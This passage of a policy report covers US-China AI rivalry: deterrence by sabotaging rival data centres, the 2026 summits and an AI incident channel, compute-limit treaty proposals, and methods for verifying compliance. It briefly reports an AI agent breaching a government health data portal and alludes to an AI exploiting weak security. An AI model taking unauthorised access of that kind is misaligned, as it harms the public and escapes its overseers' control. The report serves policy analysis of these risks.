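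Nuclear weapons give even a frightened government strong reasons to wait. The United States did not attack when the Soviet Union or China built an atomic bomb, even though everyone understood what those weapons were. A data centre looks like an ordinary business, so a leader would find it hard to explain to the public why attacking one was worth the risk of losing a city. The Cuban missile crisis shows that leaders will sometimes run that risk, but President Kennedy had aerial photographs of the missiles he wanted removed and could show them to the world. A leader who wanted to stop an intelligence explosion would have no such photographs.

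Mazarr also expects progress to be too gradual and uneven for war to look necessary at any single moment. AI may transform programming long before it changes biology or military planning, and factories will take years to turn its discoveries into weapons. The modest speed-up in AI research so far fits this view. If the speed-up stays modest, leaders could always tell themselves, usually correctly, that they still had time for something less drastic than war.

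The political scientist Sarah Kreps reaches the opposite conclusion about pace in her contribution to Perry World House's collection, where she argues that faster development could make relations more stable. The uncertain period before AGI may be the most dangerous, because each side can imagine the worst about the other. Getting through it quickly would replace rumours with facts. This might work if the facts were reassuring, but proof that one country was far ahead could provoke an attack that uncertainty had delayed.

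### What a standoff would look like from day to day

In a stable version of MAIM, both countries would build their largest data centres away from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Intelligence agencies would watch the other side's laboratories much as they watch missile sites, and cyber units would keep plans for disabling those laboratories. Officials would meet regularly to explain which kinds of research they considered threatening. In time, the two countries might let inspectors into data centres or fit chips with devices that confirm where the chips are.

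Companies could still sell ordinary AI products such as chatbots, programming agents and industrial robots, but a laboratory that handed all its research to AIs would expect sabotage. Some training runs would fail, and engineers wouldn't know whether a bug or China was responsible.

The arrangement would require each country to leave its best AI somewhat exposed, which is a lot to ask. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Delaney lists weaker security among the policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM, because it would let rivals see inside the projects. But it would also help thieves, terrorists and the AI itself. OpenAI sensibly cut its frontier models off from the live internet during training, but this also made its work harder to spy on and sabotage.

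Several RAND researchers would rather countries be able to withstand attacks than leave themselves open to them. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, disperse and harden their data centres, and stay close enough in capability that neither panics. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends a more resilient AI industry and better defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or limit its pace.

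Resilience is the safer policy if AI progresses gradually. It reduces the temptation to strike first and protects against accidents and criminals as well as foreign states. But if an intelligence explosion is likely, resilience has a serious flaw, because a well-protected laboratory could go through one and nobody could stop it. Hardened data centres would also make it easier to break a promise of restraint. MAIM offers a way to interrupt a runaway project, though with considerable danger of war.

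Neither policy would stop AI development. Abecassis has watched war games in which players representing the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI. Development slowed on both sides, but he had not seen even physical attacks stop it. War games are weak evidence about real governments, but the result matches what is known about sabotage. The extra months would improve safety only if developers used them for alignment research rather than for repairs and retaliation.

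Governments that wanted to stop superintelligence would have to draw their red line much earlier. Abecassis suggests placing it at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily than automated research. This would leave more time to respond and make it possible to deny a country the means of building superintelligence. But it would delay many useful kinds of AI, and governments would have to defend the line years before the danger was obvious.

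Hendrycks and colleagues never meant the standoff to last for decades. It depends on frontier AI needing huge, fragile data centres, which may change. As algorithms improve, developers will be able to do the same work with fewer chips in more places, until destroying a small set of targets would no longer stop them.

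## Could the two governments agree to slow down or stop?

Frontier AI depends on large data centres, which inspectors could visit. As long as it does, the United States and China could each check whether the other was keeping to an agreed limit on AI. In 2026 they agreed to talk about the technology and to warn each other of serious incidents. They have not agreed to limit what their companies may build, and each has its own reasons for not wanting to.

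### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. At the first summit, in Beijing in May, they agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former officials argue in the article that such talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Gaining such insight is a reason for either government to talk to the other, even without trust.

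Before the second summit, in Washington, the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 24 September Xi told Trump that they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Two days later both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

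The White House added that a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" would meet by November, and that both sides would adopt the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a larger aim, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The leaders also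 promised an action plan for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

Only Bessent reported the most specific result. He told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Frudd (2026) in The Epoch Times, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations".

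| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Continued dialogue on AI | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Channel for AI incidents | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Human control of AI in general | Bessent wants human judgment "firmly in command" | Xi wants AI always under human control |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it | Absent from Xinhua's account of Shenzhen |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent announced it | Absent from Xinhua's account of Shenzhen |
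| "Moderate regulations" | Trump announced them | Absent from Xinhua's account of Shenzhen |
| Limits on developing AI | None announced | None announced |

Even the agreement on terminology looks one-sided. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump proposes more cooperation on "superintelligence", while Xi still talks about "artificial intelligence".

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. Relations have improved. The two militaries held crisis communication talks in early November, and Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint statement in Shenzhen that covered nuclear risk reduction. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a memorandum on preventing military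 accidents is still unfinished, partly because of differences within the Trump administration. If officials find it this hard to agree on preventing military accidents, limits on AI will probably take much longer.

### What would count as an incident?

Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about when one government should alert the other. Paul Triolo, the consultant, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal in 2026. If one breached a similar portal in China, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's threshold, but under Chan's only if it caused serious harm. A low threshold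 would bring earlier warnings, but it would force companies to reveal many more failures to a rival.

Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and would need technical staff to handle the reports. California's law gives frontier developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fifteen days is far too long if an AI agent is spreading through another country's networks.

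Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Eight years later they signed an agreement to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Like the hotline before that agreement, the US-China AI channel lets the two governments talk but doesn't yet oblige them to.

The understanding on military AI is vaguer. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent's version extends this to all major military operations. A Czech news report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the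 rule would work or who would monitor it. Inspecting the weapons wouldn't show whether the rule was being followed, because a software change can let the same drone attack without waiting for an order.

### Why neither government wants to slow down

In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which he said could destroy the technology's potential. He told Fox News he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". In September, he had also been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

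Bessent argues for speed on security grounds. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says that AI cyberattacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. By this reasoning, each improvement in Chinese AI gives Americans another reason to hurry. The argument applies less well to accidents, since American companies' own agents caused the best-known breaches of 2026.

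Beijing dismissed Amodei's September call to slow down as "fearmongering". Amodei has also argued for keeping advanced chips from China, so his proposal could look to Beijing like a way to keep the United States ahead. China's economic plans require much wider use of AI by 2030, and its leaders have not said publicly that superintelligence is close enough to justify a delay.

Beijing's proposals concern who takes part in AI development more than how far it should go. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for human control and for testing that reflects the level of risk. It also claimed that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries. These proposals would give more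 countries a voice and weaken the case for American export controls, but they include no limit on training larger models.

These positions leave some room for a deal. Trump objects most strongly to global regulation, so he might accept a narrow bargain with Xi that no international body runs. Xi accepts the principle of human control but wants Washington to stop treating Chinese AI as a threat. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the two governments may not be able to achieve much more than the limited results of September. He said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks.

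American voters may be more cautious than their president. Roussel and colleagues report a poll for the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans did not want anyone to develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. In November the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. But voters who support caution in a survey may not choose a president because of it.

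### Proposals, from shared tests to a ban

The next step up from incident reporting would be shared testing. The two governments could exchange test methods, as Bessent suggested, while keeping their models secret, and each would learn which dangers the other took seriously. A more demanding version would let Chinese testers examine closed American models before release. The Americans and British can now download a Chinese open model such as Kimi K3 and attack it in their own laboratories, but China has no comparable access to the best American systems.

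Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* sets out three steps toward slower development. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories, companies would coordinate how fast they advance, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI employees, also addresses slowing development. Companies can begin without a treaty, as their unilateral pauses showed, but an agreement between competitors to slow down might conflict with American antitrust law. Chinese companies would also have to join, or the Americans would be relying on their lead to last.

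The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, goes further by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A treaty would have to specify where superintelligence begins and who decides whether scientists agree, which the statement, as a public appeal, leaves open.

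MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes limits on compute. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify, while preserving access to safe, existing AI applications.

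By ChinaTalk's figures, the largest Chinese training run as of October 2026 used about 20 times as many operations as MIRI's ceiling allows, so the treaty would stop companies from training another model of that size. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

### Counting chips, watching buildings and checking training runs

A government that signed any of the stricter proposals would need to know whether the other was complying. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues examine how states could check compliance with AI agreements. No single method is enough, so a workable system would combine several, and a government that wanted to cheat would have to evade them all.

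Inspectors would start by counting chips. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each serial number as a chip left the factory and later check that it was in the data centre its owner had declared. They wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the chips on the list were missing and inspectors looked for n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one gap would be

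P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips on the list were missing, a sample of 300 would reveal the problem about 95% of the time. But this works only for listed chips, so it would miss any smuggled before the count began or made in a secret factory.

How much a missing chip matters depends on the limit. The figures below assume that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its maximum for a common kind of training, and that each chip and its supporting equipment together draw 1.4 kilowatts.

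| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years | About 500 years | 22 kilowatts |
| 750 | About 39 days | About 11 years | 1 megawatt |
| 10,000 | About 3 days | About 10 months | 14 megawatts |

A limit of 10²⁶ would be much easier to enforce, because breaking it within a year would take thousands of hidden chips. MIRI's lower limit leaves a wider margin of safety, but inspectors would have to find clusters small enough to fit in an ordinary office building.

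Inspectors would also monitor the data centres. Satellites can find large sites by their construction, cooling equipment and power lines, and electricity meters can show whether a site uses more power than its declared chips need. Inspectors could monitor the cables between chips to find out what the chips are doing, because chips that train a model together normally exchange far more data than chips that answer separate customers' questions. They could also require slow connections between groups of chips, so that the groups could serve customers but would struggle to train a large model together.

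This method would miss some kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing time is spent generating a model's attempts at a task, which looks a lot like answering customers' requests. Engineers are also finding ways to train models over slower connections. A developer could exploit both by spreading its work among several sites.

Inspectors could learn more by checking a training run. The developer would save copies of the model's weights at regular intervals and record the data and settings it used between them. Inspectors would repeat the training for a few of those intervals and see whether they got nearly the same weights. They could then add up the operations for the whole run and compare the total with the limit. The developer would find it hard to keep a false record because it wouldn't know in advance which intervals the inspectors would choose.

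These records contain the secrets that laboratories most want to protect. The two governments could check them in a sealed facility whose computers revealed only whether the records matched, but each would suspect the other of tampering with the equipment. Even a perfect check would miss training on undeclared chips, as well as small experiments that led to better algorithms. To detect these, inspectors would have to rely partly on interviews, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers would face much greater danger in China than in the United States, so this part of the system would favour Beijing.

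### What happened with missiles and germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is an encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in about three years. Although hostile, they also opened some of their most sensitive sites to each other's inspectors, who watched the gates of a missile factory in each country. But inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

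The first US-Soviet strategic arms agreement, signed in 1972, shows the danger of limiting the wrong thing. It froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, and both countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. They largely kept to the limits, but the agreement did not restrict the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides added more. A cap on chips would similarly lead researchers to get more from each chip through better algorithms.

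The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, failed because it had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it inside an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a breach but couldn't prove it. Defectors later told Western governments much of what could not be learned from satellites, but Russia did not acknowledge the programme until President Yeltsin did so in 1992.

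Frontier training still needs large data centres, which, like missiles, are easier to count than flasks of bacteria. But as in biology, a laboratory that develops dangerous AI looks much like one that develops useful AI, and may be the same one. Compute limits would work best while AI depended on large hardware, and would become harder to enforce as it depended more on ideas.

### Cheating, better algorithms and a frozen lead

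Sceptics say that a government would have too much to gain from cheating. Inspectors are useful only if

time to detect + time to respond < time the cheat needs to gain a dangerous advantage

A country that could build superintelligence two months after breaking a treaty would have little reason to fear a report of the violation that took three months. This is a serious objection to an agreement signed in the middle of an intelligence explosion. An agreement signed earlier, with a limit set well below the dangerous level, would allow more time to catch violations. Small violations matter less if the cheating country would need years to turn them into an important lead, and the threat of sanctions, sabotage or lost chip supplies could deter even large ones.

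Better algorithms are a harder problem, because they weaken a limit on compute each year unless governments lower it. The largest Chinese run of October 2026 was about 20 times MIRI's limit. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, a run at the limit could match it in less than three years (3^2.7 is about 20). If efficiency improves tenfold a year, that would take about 16 months. Smaller models pose a similar problem, since Z.AI says its GLM-5.4 already matches much larger ones.

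Supporters can reply that the limit would slow improvements in algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. They are probably right, though nobody knows how large the slowdown would be. MIRI would restrict the research as well, but checking what scientists think about is far more intrusive than counting their chips. MIRI itself warns that changes in how people develop AI could make the agreement less effective. A treaty could still give researchers several years to work on alignment, but it could not safely stay unchanged for decades.

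The other main objection is that a pause would lock in an unfair advantage or give one away. Beijing sees a freeze as permanent second place, while Washington can see it as helping China. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", citing Alibaba's plans to spend more than $53 billion on its path to superintelligence. That is a strong objection to the US pausing alone, but it hardly applies to a pause that China also had to keep.

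A mutual pause could still favour either side, depending on what it covered. If it stopped all frontier training, American companies would keep their better models. If it stopped training but let both countries build chips, China could use the time to close its hardware gap. Negotiators would have to limit both training and chip production, or compensate the disadvantaged side. The 1972 agreement left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers, and Washington accepted this because it was ahead in warheads and bombers. A similar bargain might work for AI, since the United States is stronger in chips and models and China is stronger in electricity and manufacturing.

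### What a first binding agreement would need

The two governments could start by agreeing to share information, without a pause. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, without limiting the launches themselves. A similar agreement on AI could require each government to report serious accidents and to give notice before any training run above a set size. This would take the companies little time, and it would require both governments to find out who was training what, which they would need to know before they could enforce a limit.

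To be binding, even this modest agreement would need several things that the 2026 understandings lack:

- A written text in both languages that defines a reportable run or incident in numbers, such as operations used or computers affected
- Laws in both countries that make companies report to their governments and give officials the power to check
- A declared list of large data centres, including those that American or Chinese companies rent abroad, and a right to inspect a sample
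- A way to protect trade secrets, and a rule for what happens when one side refuses an inspection
- Regular reviews, so that the numbers keep up with better chips and algorithms

A later agreement to limit training would need all of this, along with agreed penalties and enough warning of a breach to respond. It would also have to cover other countries with advanced chips and deal with open models that people had already downloaded. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. Trump could sign an executive agreement more quickly, but the next president could abandon it more easily.

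Whether a pause serves a country's interests depends on how much worse its leaders think losing control of AI would be than losing the race, and neither government talks as though it considers the difference large enough to justify one. A trade might still persuade them to take a first step. Washington could allow more chip sales to China if inspectors could verify where the chips were and what they were being used for. China would gain computing power, and the United States would have a better idea of how much China has. But this offer may not stay attractive for long. Bessent says China is ordering few H200s while it tries to build its own chips, and the more it makes, the less Washington can offer in return for inspections.
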